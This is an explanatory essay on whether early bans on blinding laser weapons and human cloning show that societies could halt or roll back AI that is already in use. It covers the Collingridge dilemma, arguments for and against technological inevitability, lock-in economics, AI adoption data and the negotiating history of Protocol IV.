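# Banning a technology before it is used and withdrawing one already in use: what the precedents say about AI

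## The argument from timing

A preemptive ban prohibits something before it is in regular use. (The term is unrelated to preemption in US law, by which federal law overrides state law.) The 1995 treaty against blinding laser weapons and some countries' laws against human cloning come up often in debates about artificial intelligence. People who want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI cite such bans as evidence that societies can forgo a technology. A common reply is that both bans came before anyone depended on the technology, whereas companies already sell AI, investors have financed it, and many people and firms rely on it.

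A preemptive ban is easy to confuse with two other kinds of limit, a rollback and a freeze. A rollback is the withdrawal, by law or by its makers' decision, of a technology already in regular use. A freeze leaves existing versions in use but forbids new or more powerful ones. Rules about dogs in a block of flats can illustrate all three. If the owner forbids dogs in the leases before the first tenant moves in, that is a preemptive ban. If the owner orders tenants to give up dogs they already have, that is an attempt at a rollback, and the tenants are likely to resist. If tenants may keep their present dogs but may not get another, the rule is a freeze.

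### What the two bans prohibit

The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), usually called Protocol IV, is the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It forbids states to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, or to transfer them to anyone else. Blinding someone by accident with a laser meant for another military purpose does not breach it, and it has no clause on research, development or production.

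A patchwork of national laws bans reproductive cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of an existing person. Many of these laws followed the news of Dolly, a sheep cloned from a cell of another sheep. Governments hurried to outlaw a procedure that "had never been done or even tried", as the Stanford law professor Henry Greely put it in STAT's *Cloning humans is technically possible. It's curious no one has tried* (2020). Greely notes that some countries had legislated before Dolly and that many never have. In the United States, the House of Representatives passed a ban in July 2001, but the Senate never voted on the counterpart bill, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*.

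*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an early and influential case for restraint, argues against the assumption that slowing down a technology would be radical and unheard-of. Grace lists human cloning among the valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics appear to have held back. The list also includes medical research, where US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year. Grace infers that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces pushing the other way are weaker than most people think.

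A few months earlier, Matthijs Maas compiled a longer historical record in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, for example, and abandoned most of them. Maas mentions neither lasers nor cloning, but argues that such cases get too little attention because people remember the weapons that armies built, while those that were never built are largely forgotten and later assumed to have been unworkable. Cloning shows how hindsight can create this impression. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf recalls a magazine cover that presented a blond child as a clone born in 1999. The story was fiction, and it assumed that scientists would simply go ahead while ethicists fretted.

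The laser ban entered the argument through the campaign against "killer robots", weapons that would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. In November 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* urged diplomats to use the laser ban as a model for banning these weapons. Advocates of limits on AI in general have since cited similar precedents. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, names human cloning among the technologies that humanity chose not to develop or chose to stop advancing. Some who cite the precedents claim little for them. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a presentation of a draft treaty, concludes from history only that similar things "have been done before to some extent".

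### The reply in premises

People usually make the point about timing in a sentence or two, which hides how many separate claims it contains. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

Premise 1: The bans on blinding lasers and human cloning succeeded.

Premise 2: They succeeded because the technology was not yet in use.

Premise 3: AI is in use.

Conclusion: The two bans therefore give no reason to expect that societies can restrain AI.

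The argument only removes two pieces of evidence that restraining AI could work. It does not establish that restraint is impossible, and someone could accept all of it and still expect restraint to work because of other cases.

Premise 1 looks like the safest of the three because no army has fielded blinding lasers in war and no cloned child is known to exist, but absence alone does not show that a ban worked. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of historical case studies, looks for situations in which some actor might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms to others. By that standard, the relevant evidence is how much armies wanted the lasers, how much anyone wanted cloned children, and whether the law stopped them. If many countries never passed a law against cloning children and nobody has cloned a child there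 either, the laws cannot be the whole explanation.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is a causal claim. An early version of that premise appears in Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), a response to Human Rights Watch about autonomous weapons. Drawing on two historical studies, Crootof lists twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. One is that no state has yet integrated the weapon into its armed forces. The others include an ineffective weapon, other means to the same military end, a clear and narrow prohibition, and violations that can be identified.

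Crootof's own account explains the laser ban largely by those other conditions. States knew exactly what they were giving up, which was not much. They kept lasers for aiming, and they could often get the same result with "dazzlers", which blind a person only temporarily. The weapon's lack of use may therefore have contributed to the ban, or it may only have coincided with the conditions that did.

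Two bans that both came early cannot show how much the timing mattered without cases where the timing differed. Crootof mentions one other commonly cited preemptive weapons ban, on projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. States agreed to it in 1899, but the armies of the First World War used gas anyway, so banning a weapon early does not guarantee that the ban will hold. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, by contrast, led to the withdrawal of CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals that industry was already using on a large scale. The history of such rollbacks is the main test of premise 2. If they are reasonably common, the premise has to be weakened from "because the technology was not yet in use" to something like "more easily because it was not yet in use". The two bans would then give less reason for hope about AI, rather than none.

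Nobody disputes that premise 3 is true of chatbots. How much follows from it depends on how deeply people rely on AI, what has happened when governments or companies tried to withdraw an AI system, and what "AI" refers to. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a halt, proposes what is called a freeze above: people could keep using ChatGPT, but developing more capable systems would be forbidden. Premise 3 is then false of the systems that would be forbidden, although it is true of the ones people would keep.

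That distinction only partly answers the reply, because the unbuilt systems grow out of the ones on sale. Maas, though sympathetic to restraint, concedes that it helped in past cases that the technology needed long development, with an uncertain payoff and "no intermediate profitable use cases", and that this condition seems absent or weaker for AI.

### What "before use" can mean

All of this treats "in use" as though it were a single line that a technology crosses on a particular day. Technologies pass through several stages:

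- Research: people investigate whether the thing is possible.
- Working prototype: somebody has made one that functions.
- Production: manufacturers can turn it out in quantity.
- First use: somebody employs it for its purpose, outside a test.
- Wide reliance: people, firms or states have arranged their affairs around it, so that removing it would impose costs on them. A technology at this stage is an embedded technology.

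"Before deployment" can mean before almost any of these stages, and participants in the laser debate referred to several of them. Human Rights Watch records that China welcomed the prohibition of a weapon "before it had actually been used". The UN Secretary-General had asked governments to act before the lasers "became a reality", which sounds more like the prototype stage. Yet the International Committee of the Red Cross was warning the same conference that large-scale manufacture and export were about to begin. Human cloning had not got past research when the bans came. The usual reply therefore treats the two standard precedents as a pair even though the technologies were banned at different stages.

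Whether a technology counts as already in use can depend on how it is defined. In November 2015, Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet", while Crootof wrote that autonomous weapons were "in development and in use today". Human Rights Watch was counting only machines that would act without meaningful human control. Crootof counted any system capable of independently selecting and engaging a target, and pointed out that there was no agreed distinction between the weapons already in service and "fully" autonomous ones.

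The stage at which lawmakers adopt a ban can differ from the stage the ban forbids. States adopted Protocol IV when production was near, but it forbids use and transfer, so a state could continue research without breaching it. For AI, rules at different stages would differ considerably in practice. A commenter on *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. A rule about products might forbid a company to publish a model that tells people to commit crimes, while a rule about research would forbid the company to have a model that is good at this at any point during training. The research rule is much more demanding and, as the commenter admits, might be hard to formalise.

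A single AI model can also be hard to place on the line from development to use, or can move back along it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic later offered the public a scaled-back version, Fable 5, then disabled both models when the US government barred foreign nationals from using them, as Miotti (2026) recounts in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. In April the model already worked but the general public could not use it, so whether a ban then would have come "before deployment" depends on which stage counts as deployment.

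### The Collingridge dilemma

The idea that a society's ability to control a technology depends on timing is older than both the laser treaty and Dolly. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people need to know that they will occur and be able to change the technology, but Collingridge argued that people seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at once. Early on, they can still change course but do not know enough to justify it. Evgeny Morozov chose a shorter version of this point for Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Later, the harms are apparent, but control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

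Premise 2 relies on the second half of the dilemma, that a technology becomes harder to control over time, and writers have given several reasons for this. Collingridge's own, quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), was that a technology becomes part of the economic and social fabric. People adapt their habits to it, and other technologies come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political obstacle: groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and resist control. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that a technology is easier to copy once it exists, because other countries can see that it works and what it is good for, and the necessary designs and skills are already there.

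These obstacles begin at different stages. Copying becomes easier as soon as there is a working prototype, and interest groups can form around a technology that has investors but no customers. Full dependence develops only once the technology is widely relied on. Whether a past ban counts as early therefore depends on which obstacle matters most. Blinding lasers were well past the research stage when they were banned in 1995. If copying is the main obstacle, that ban came rather late, although it still held. It was early enough if the main obstacle is dependence.

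The early half of the dilemma gets less attention in arguments about AI, but it is a problem for anyone who favours preemptive bans, because lawmakers have to know what harm they want to prevent. They knew this with blinding lasers, since the harm was the weapon's purpose, and Crootof describes its effects as "well-understood, predictable, and limited". Advanced AI is a harder case. Grace had heard people object to slowing it down on the grounds that regulators cannot understand something that does not exist yet. Grace answers that obstruction requires little understanding, since clumsy rules slow down whole industries all the time. That may be right if the aim is only to slow a field down. It is less help to someone who wants to stop one kind of system and still allow useful related ones, as the drafters of Protocol IV did when they allowed lasers for targeting and range-finding.

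Collingridge called late control "costly and slow" but did not conclude that it was hopeless. Much of the book is about ways to make it less costly, such as keeping alternatives available and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect these methods. Collingridge also preferred many small production units to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure, because small units leave more room to change direction.

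Today's most capable AI systems come from the kind of large, expensive infrastructure that Collingridge warned about, which gives its owners more to lose from a halt. But Miotti finds some comfort in its size. Data centres that draw as much power as a small city show up in satellite images, so governments could check whether anyone was breaking a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people.

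## The case that AI is too embedded to forgo

People who think it is too late to forgo AI often treat two arguments as one. The argument from incentives is that AI is so valuable that somebody will build it whatever anyone else decides, and it would apply even to a technology that nobody had used yet. The argument from embedding is that so many people, firms and states already rely on AI that withdrawing it now would be too disruptive. Only this second argument depends on people already relying on the technology, so it is the one that would explain why the timing of a ban matters.

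### The argument from incentives

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job in the economy, have made a particularly bold case. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares civilisation to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley". They argue that obstacles such as a ban on a technology only delay the water's arrival at the valley floor.

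As part of their evidence, Barnett and colleagues note that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for two rival inventors filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. If several people are close to an invention, stopping one of them achieves little. They see the same pattern in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

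They anticipate the objection that societies have held back nuclear power and human cloning. They answer that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams also provide electricity. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many states built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Cloning seems to them "a genuine counterexample", but they give it little weight because it has been feasible for only about one human generation and would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They think AI offers such advantages because machines could in principle do any task, and a country that declined to adopt it would quickly fall far behind.

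Barnett and colleagues argue that people left cloning alone because its benefits would come too slowly, whereas the usual reply credits the early timing of the bans. If they are right, a ban on a technology with quick benefits would fail however early it came, and a ban on one with slow benefits might hold even if it came late. Someone who accepts their argument would still expect limits on AI to fail, but would have less reason to think that timing decided whether the earlier bans held.

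Two of the three, Erdil and Besiroglu, had already made a more cautious version of the case in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They ask whether regulation could stop AI from causing "explosive growth", meaning a year in which world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak. They point out that there are few historical cases of regulating a technology that could multiply output tenfold, because few such technologies, if any, have existed. Their closest comparisons are the farming methods of the Neolithic and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Britain tried to keep those machines to itself by banning their export and forbidding skilled workers to emigrate. From the 1780s to the 1840s people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Britain eventually repealed the bans as futile.

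Britain used the machines on a large scale while trying to deny them to competitors, so its failure shows how hard it is for one country to stop a valuable technology from spreading. That is a real problem for any country that hopes to restrain AI alone, but it is poor evidence about what would happen if the main producers all agreed to stop. Nobody has managed to hold back a technology that could multiply output tenfold, but hardly anyone has tried, so the shortage of cases is little evidence either way about whether it can be done.

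Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "unlikely" but possible that regulation would block explosive growth. They accept that AI's need for data and computing power makes regulation seem more plausible than it did a decade earlier. But they worry that regulators will lose some of this advantage as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. They cite an estimate that image-recognition algorithms double in efficiency every nine months. At that rate, a training run that needs 1,000 chips today would need about 60 in three years and would no longer require the giant data centres that Miotti hopes to spot by satellite.

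They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect and has not stopped proliferation. The comparison is less discouraging than they suggest if Maas is right about how many nuclear weapons programmes states abandoned.

### Objections to inevitability

*Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, is a detailed reply to Mechanize. Drago took the name from John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He argues that people invent technologies rather than discovering them in a fixed order, that societies can steer which ones come first, that AI that helps workers might compete with AI that replaces them, and that full automation would have existential stakes.

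Drago argues against the idea of a fixed order by noting that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, although they could have used wheelbarrows. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the wheel eventually arrived. Drago expects this sort of answer and objects that it makes their position impossible to refute, because whenever a society forgoes a technology, they can say that the technology was not decisive or will come later.

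The objection is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues give an independent reason to think cloning would pay off slowly, so they are not simply calling it unimportant because nobody did it. But they set no date by which cloning must arrive if their theory is right, so even a 200-year ban would count as a delay. They also concede that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible, and a delay of a few decades might be enough for someone who wants time to make AI safe.

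Drago's best example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels long had no good substitute, but governments and investors paid for unprofitable solar and wind power until it could compete on price. The Mechanize argument depends on AI having no substitute, and this example suggests that people can sometimes create one. It is harder to say what could replace a machine able to do any job. Drago proposes AI systems that are expert in one field and assistants that make people more productive, but admits there is no guarantee they would be competitive.

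Both sides have a commercial interest. Workshop Labs is building such assistants, and the Mechanize essay ends by advertising jobs for software engineers. Mechanize's founders say only that the outcome is fixed and that they want to reach it sooner, so Drago is unfair to them when he remarks that nobody needs to recruit for an outcome that is bound to happen. Kulveit objects more convincingly in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that their argument leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. If it did, past failures would be a poor guide.

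### How use creates resistance to removal

The argument from embedding does not require any view about whether inventions are inevitable. It starts from what happens after people adopt a technology.

Suppose an insurance company begins using AI to assess claims. At first it could easily stop, because its staff still know how to do the work. But it has paid to install the system, and the supplier has borrowed money to build data centres. That money is spent whether or not the company keeps the AI, so strictly speaking it is no reason to continue. But the supplier's owners and lenders were counting on the income, and they will resist losing it.

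Experienced assessors then learn to supervise the AI instead of judging claims themselves, and new recruits never learn to judge claims without it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes a similar process with the QWERTY keyboard. Its inventor chose the layout in 1873 to stop an early typewriter from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, so it stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem.

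Next, the company redesigns its work around the AI. It might promise customers a decision within an hour, which its old claims department could not have managed. Removing the AI would then mean breaking that promise and rebuilding the department. Something like this may be starting in business software. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 32% of respondents worked for organisations that had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. If those organisations need AI to maintain what they have built, they will find that AI harder to give up than a chatbot that drafts emails.

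Suppliers come to depend on the technology too. Data centres need so much memory that chipmakers cannot keep up. Techzine's *Quarterly results* reports a record margin of 72% at Samsung and revenue growth of 198% at its competitor SK Hynix. A halt to AI would hurt both companies, although chatbots are not the main business of either.

People who gain from a technology also have a reason to organise in its defence. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says in *Empowering Small Business* (2026) that AI use is leading to job growth in small firms. Official figures give this little support. In a US Census Bureau survey run between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The answers were similar for firms of different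 sizes.

Finally, the state may itself come to rely on AI. To withdraw it, a government would have to order its own agencies and armed forces to give it up, and it might fear that rival governments would not do the same. Erdil and Besiroglu expect that if having better AI becomes a matter of national security, any international agreement to slow AI down will be imperfect.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

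Adoption can make a technology more attractive to keep, as well as harder to leave. Railways, for example, benefit from using the same track gauge as the lines they connect to, as the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, built a simple model of how it can produce lock-in, where past adoption makes switching hard even when a better option exists.

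In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to do the same job. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks a technology and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but all also gain from choosing what others have chosen.

Take a buyer who prefers B. Leaving other people aside, A is worth *a* to this buyer and B is worth *b*, which is larger. Each person who has already adopted a technology adds a further *s* to its value. If *n*A people have adopted A and *n*B have adopted B, then A is worth *a* + *s* × *n*A and B is worth *b* + *s* × *n*B. The buyer therefore chooses A, the technology they like less, once

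*n*A − *n*B > (*b* − *a*) / *s*

A buyer who prefers B will still choose A if A's lead in adopters exceeds the value of that preference divided by the gain from each extra adopter. If the preference is worth 2 and each adopter adds 0.1, the threshold is 20. When A is 21 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A. That widens the lead, so every later buyer chooses A as well.

Luck can decide which technology reaches the threshold first, so the winner need not be the better one. Suppose the people who prefer A do so as strongly as others prefer B, so that the threshold is 20 in both directions. A and B then start with equal chances, but if early buyers happen to put A seven ahead, its chance of eventually taking the whole market rises to about two in three.

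The threshold applies to new buyers. Nobody in the model ever gives up what they have chosen, so it cannot show how hard it would be to make existing users stop, but it does help explain why they would not stop one at a time. In the 1983 paper, Arthur imagines an island where drivers have settled on one side of the road. Small rewards for individual drivers who changed sides would probably achieve nothing, because nobody wants to be the only one to change. A government could still move everyone at once, as Sweden did in 1967. Similarly, a ban on AI would bind a firm's competitors as well as the firm itself, which would remove part of what deters a single firm from giving AI up, at least within the countries that took part.

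Even without a ban, a large enough subsidy can break lock-in. Suppose that technology A is 220 adopters ahead of B. The lead is worth 22 to each new buyer, so those who prefer B by 2 still favour A by 20, and those who prefer A by 2 favour it by 24. A subsidy of 1 for choosing B changes nobody's mind, but a subsidy of 25 wins over everybody. Arthur likewise says that small subsidies cannot revive the losing technology, while large ones "drive the dominant choice out". Each further adopter of A adds 0.1 to the subsidy required, so lock-in becomes more expensive to undo over time.

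How well AI fits the model is unclear. Arthur notes that popularity can also make a technology less attractive, because demand pushes up the price of its inputs. Something similar has happened with AI hardware. According to The Wealth Advisor, Meta raised its 2026 spending forecast largely because it expected to pay more for components. AI may well have increasing returns in some respects and diminishing returns in others.

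### How much people rely on AI

At the start of December 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Chinese news item, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The share of firms that use AI is harder to establish because surveys count different things.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI for anything in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) calculates a recent average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees (*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

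Other estimates are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for AI in September 2026 at more than half. But that figure covers only businesses in the records of the payments company Ramp (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026), and these may not be typical. The McKinsey survey's figure is nearly nine in ten, but more than a third of its respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

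*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) gives a better indication than any of these figures of how much a firm would lose by giving up AI. It reports a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. While 69% of the firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. A firm in that position could probably have stopped using AI without much trouble.

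That evidence is almost a year old, though, and firms have since adopted AI more widely and given it larger tasks. In the McKinsey survey, the share of respondents at large organisations who reported scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed also expected AI to do somewhat more for productivity in future, raising it by an average of 1.4% over three years.

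One way to tell whether people depend on AI or merely use it is to ask what they would do if it stopped working tomorrow. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like questions as Google. People who ask it those questions could return to a search engine, and an executive who uses AI for an hour or two a week could go back to writing their own emails. The insurance company that no longer has anyone able to assess a claim would have more difficulty. Nobody has counted how many users could easily go back and how many could not, but the surveys suggest that most firms still could have in early 2026.

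The companies that build and supply AI have much more to lose. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital spending by the largest cloud-computing companies at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, with about $1.1 trillion forecast for 2027. Not all of this goes on AI, and part of it is a bet on models that do not exist yet. Still, the 2026 figure equals roughly 2.5% of annual US economic output, so a sudden stop would have effects well beyond the companies themselves. Their shareholders could lose money too, though they do not always welcome the spending. Meta's shares fell by about 6% after it raised its spending forecast.

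The companies that make AI therefore seem to rely on it more than the people who use it. This affects the politics of withdrawing AI, because a few companies that each stand to lose billions can organise more easily than a billion people who would each lose a little.

Governments' enthusiasm for AI is easier to observe than their dependence on it. Willison recounts that in September 2026 the White House issued an executive order on "Super Intelligence", and the Census Bureau then changed its survey to ask firms about their use of "Super Intelligence or SI". The bureau's examples include marketing and customer service, so the new name covers ordinary AI rather than machines that surpass people. A government this keen on AI is unlikely to ban it, but a later one could reverse that position. Dependence would constrain any government, for example if its army or tax office could no longer function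 without AI.

### Whether costly means impossible

If reliance on AI is deep, or soon will be, removing it would be expensive. Removal would be impossible only if no government would ever consider the harm bad enough to justify the expense, or if none could enforce a decision to remove it. High costs alone do not establish either condition. Governments accepted such costs when they withdrew CFCs, and how much they would accept to remove AI depends on how dangerous they believe it to be.

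The cost also depends on how AI is removed. A phase-out, in which models are withdrawn in stages by a set date, would do the insurance company far less harm than switching off every model overnight, because the company would have time to train assessors again. Some of the equipment would wear out soon anyway. In one calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a data-centre chip lasts three years. If owners could use their existing chips until they wore out, but could not replace them, they would recover more of what they had spent. They would still lose the profits they expected from later chips, and their buildings and power supplies would last longer than three years.

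Competition between countries is a harder obstacle to overcome. A country that gave up AI on its own would bear the whole burden and might fall behind, as Barnett and colleagues argue. An agreement among the main producers would reduce this problem, but each could gain by cheating, and cheating would become easier as training became cheaper. However, this obstacle would exist even if nobody relied on AI yet, so it does not support the claim that AI differs from lasers and cloning because it is already in use.

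Removing AI becomes more expensive the longer it is delayed, because more firms reorganise their work around it. The share of US firms using AI rose by about seven percentage points in less than a year. Unless the cost of removal is already too high, this is a reason for anyone who thinks AI may have to be withdrawn to act sooner rather than give up.

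## How close blinding lasers were to use when they were banned

States banned blinding lasers in October 1995, when a Chinese company was already advertising one and the US Army had just ordered fifty units of another. Attempts to ban them began about two decades earlier and failed, largely because few governments believed that anyone would soon build such weapons. The history of the negotiations suggests that the ban came fairly late and that another attempt before then would probably have failed too, whereas the usual reply about AI is that the ban succeeded because it came early.

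### From science fiction to the arms fair

Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers during the talks that led to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but other states rejected it, according to *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015). Sweden tried again in 1986, this time with Switzerland, at an international conference of the Red Cross. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) gives a detailed account of what followed. It is a participant's account, because Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for the ban.

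A few governments that were interested in the weapons opposed the 1986 proposal. Delegations debated it little, because most knew nothing about such lasers and took them for science fiction. In 1987 Sweden told the UN General Assembly that it was already technically possible to build a laser whose main effect would be to blind soldiers for life, and got the same response.

The ICRC then began to follow military journals, found signs that such lasers were in development, and called four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At the first, the experts discussed whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons and whether existing law forbade their use. At the second, they studied what a battlefield laser does to the eye. At the third, they compared blindness with other war injuries, because states that opposed a ban argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead. At the last,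 in April 1991, the participants included 37 officials from 22 countries. They disagreed about whether blinding was already illegal, but most wanted a new treaty on it.

Their governments still did not act. Doswald-Beck blames a few countries that wanted the weapons and many others that saw no urgency. Some officials also found it hard to accept that law could limit the injuries an army inflicts on enemy soldiers, especially when the weapon neither killed nor struck at random.

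The opportunity for a treaty came from a conference to review the 1980 convention, which France requested in 1993 mainly so that states could tighten the convention's rules on landmines. Sweden had to press hard just to keep other topics open for discussion. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding lasers, and only the United States openly opposed one.

That spring the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published shortly before the review conference, reports that the device weighed about 33 kilograms with its tripod and could injure eyes two to three kilometres away. The sales leaflet presented injuring eyes as one of its main uses. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a laser that was mounted on an M16 rifle and could burn a retina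 from about 900 metres. It planned to acquire roughly 2,500.

Doswald-Beck credits the two devices, which had looked like bad news for the campaign, with ending the indifference of ministries that had expected such weapons in the distant future, if ever. The devices also showed that the lasers were unlikely to remain limited to a few armies.

Sweden's first attempt at a ban failed, and it succeeded only when the weapons were nearly on the market, which is the opposite of what we would expect if earlier bans were easier. Other circumstances had also changed. Peters (1996) describes in *Blinding Laser Weapons* how the Pentagon worried about Soviet lasers during the 1980s, but by 1995 the Soviet Union no longer existed. States also had a review conference where they could add a protocol, which they had lacked before. Even so, the sequence fits the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, when people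 can still stop a technology but see no convincing reason to.

### The Pentagon changes its mind

US Army lawyers concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful. In February 1995 President Clinton told members of Congress that talks about lasers might distract from the more urgent problem of landmines. Peters, a Human Rights Watch consultant who attended the conference, finds this argument unconvincing because those members were prominent campaigners against mines.

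Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes in May, and the Pentagon began a review of its policy. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in support of a ban. The Army nevertheless signed a $16.8 million contract for fifty of the rifle-mounted lasers on 31 August. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and would support negotiations to ban their use.

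The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September. Delegates settled the wording of the laser protocol on 5 October, and on the same day the Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser. The conference adopted the protocol, as Protocol IV, on 13 October.

Perry was giving up little. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons, and it had not fully fielded any of them. After interviewing people who worked on these programmes, Human Rights Watch concluded that the weapons had very limited military use. A gunner could not easily tell whether the beam had hit anything, and long-range "smart" weapons already did most of what the lasers were meant to do in a large battle. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban, so it had a reason to play down the weapons' value, but Perry also found little support for blinding among senior officers. One of his officials said there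 were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

The episode also shows that investment does not always make a technology impossible to give up. The Pentagon could cancel its most advanced portable laser weapon, after years of spending, because no army unit yet depended on it. But AI companies have invested far more and have far more political influence than the manufacturer that lost this contract, so the case does not show that AI would be as easy to give up.

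On the scale from research to wide reliance, blinding lasers were close to production when they were banned, and some may already have been used. Doswald-Beck mentions a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on British warships in the early 1980s and calls it the only blinding laser that any country had deployed. The United States sent two systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War, but troops did not use them. US military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. In the Gulf War, an American soldier lost the sight of one eye after seeing a red flash from an Iraqi bunker, though the flash could have come from a rangefinder. The common claim that nobody had used blinding lasers before the ban is therefore uncertain, although no army had come to rely on them.

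### What the ban leaves alone

Perry's phrase "specifically designed" went into the treaty, and delegates argued about what it meant. The Americans said it covered a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions. The French took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". At the ICRC's urging, delegates wrote the American reading into the text, so a laser designed to blind falls under the ban even if it also does something else.

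The treaty protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. It also exempts blindness that is a side effect of using lasers against optical equipment. Peters considers this a significant gap, because a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person looking through them before it damages the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding someone in this way would be deliberate and so could not count as a side effect.

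Ten states wanted to ban production too. Four states objected that this would require verification and that the conference had no time to negotiate it. The chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. Austria suggested a much weaker clause, under which states would consult one another about any problems, but that was also dropped for lack of time. Austria did win a ban on transfers, after warning that a member state might otherwise pass the weapons to a country outside the treaty.

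Protocol IV has no means of checking whether anyone is cheating. Checking would have been difficult anyway, because some military rangefinders have technical specifications similar to those of laser weapons. A treaty can work without verification when hardly anyone wants what it forbids. A ban on more powerful AI could not rely on such low demand, because the companies and governments it restrained might want the forbidden systems very much.

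The drafters also avoided having to predict how lasers would develop. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the treaty sets no limit on a laser's power and refers only to its intended use. AI legislation could copy this approach for a product built to do one harmful thing. The approach is less helpful for a general-purpose model, which Lamberth and Scharre compare to electricity, because its makers do not design it specifically for any of the harms people fear. Lawmakers would have to draw the line somewhere else, for example at the computing power used in training.

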